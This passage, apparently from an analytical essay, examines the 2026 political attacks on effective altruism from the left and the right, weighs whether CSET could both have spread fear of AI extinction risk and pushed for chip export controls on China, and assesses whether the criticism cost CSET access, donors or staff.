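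The attacks became much harsher in September 2026. Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had accused the effective-altruism movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the military into submission. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, called its ideology "dangerous". Their hostility is potentially more serious for CSET than anything in *Jacobin*, because the two men run the department whose staff CSET most wants to advise.

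But the reports that followed focused on other organizations. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) singled out RAND and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and compared AI safety experts to the people who had moderated social media. The conservative Bull Moose Project estimated that donors around Coefficient Giving had spent $5.9 billion. The New York Post used the report in a story that also quoted Nathan Leamer of Build American AI, an advocacy group. He said "AI doomerism" would make America "fall behind in the global AI race". *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, a commentary on the story, called it "deceptive even for" the Post.

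*How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026), an investigation for the conservative *Stanford Review*, focused on two nonprofits that had supported an open letter by AI company employees. Wang traced their leaders' old jobs, political donations and an account on the EA Forum. Davis had used much the same method from the left. It can show that people know one another or share a funder, but not that they planned anything together. It would easily connect Toner to effective altruism but reveal little about most of her staff.

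Davis later turned to a different complaint in Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026). He reported that Coefficient Giving had devoted nearly $490 million of its roughly $840 million in grants for 2025, or about 58%, to long-term and existential risk, and only about $150 million to global health and development. He described the movement as an insular subculture that supported its own members through conferences, think tanks and fellowships. That description fits CSET poorly, since much of its staff came from outside the movement.

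### Can CSET have spread fear of extinction and promoted rivalry with China?

The charges in Politico and *Jacobin* seem to conflict. Someone who thinks AI might kill everyone has a strong reason to want the United States and China to slow down together, while someone who wants to beat China has a reason to ignore warnings of that danger. Leamer's complaint adds to the apparent conflict, because he accused AI's critics of helping China, while Davis accused CSET of provoking it.

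The charges are compatible, though, as descriptions of the wider network. Matsakis (2023) reported in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* that some groups linked to effective altruism wanted limits on advanced AI and others wanted tighter controls on chips for China. Both policies could reduce the number of organizations able to build the most dangerous systems. The Washington Examiner also found that many effective altruists supported chip controls, partly because they thought Chinese researchers lacked safeguards.

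One person could also hold both views. In his Senate testimony of March 2021, Khan said the United States should control chip exports so that democracies would lead, and should also look for ways to work with China to "build confidence and avoid races to the bottom". Davis found this paradoxical, but the United States negotiated arms control treaties with the Soviet Union while refusing to sell it advanced technology, and few people thought those policies contradicted each other.

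Neither charge describes CSET as a whole very well. Murdick's calm testimony to the Senate does not fit Politico's account. The charge about China has better evidence, because CSET researchers did recommend controls and some later helped the government carry them out. But that charge has much less to do with effective altruism than Davis supposed. The more influence CSET had on chip controls, the more it resembled other Washington security think tanks, many of which wanted the same policy for ordinary military reasons.

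### Whether the criticism cost CSET anything

There is no public evidence that CSET lost access, donors or staff because of the criticism. Republican-led committees continued to hear its witnesses, and its list of donors grew. No researcher is known to have resigned over Open Philanthropy's money. CSET's staff did shrink, but the approaching end of its main grants is a more likely reason than bad publicity.

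The OpenAI dispute does not seem to have hurt Toner at CSET either, since she became its interim leader less than two years later. RAND had more trouble than CSET. Members of Congress objected to its planned research partnership with the federal standards agency, but no agency is known to have received a similar warning about working with CSET.

One reason may be that few people in the security world were thinking about effective altruism. Dan deBeaubien, who led AI research at the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training company, told VentureBeat in early 2024 that he and his colleagues didn't "have a lot of effective altruism conversations". He had heard of the movement but seemed to regard it as something like an AI ethics group. An analyst who needed a paper on Chinese chip factories would have had little reason to care whether the paper's funder belonged to the movement.

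A loss of access would be hard to see from outside, because officials don't announce that they have stopped reading a think tank's reports. CSET's latest annual report gives no total for briefings, so readers could not detect a moderate decline from it. The report also covers only 2025, before the Pentagon's leaders began attacking effective altruism by name.
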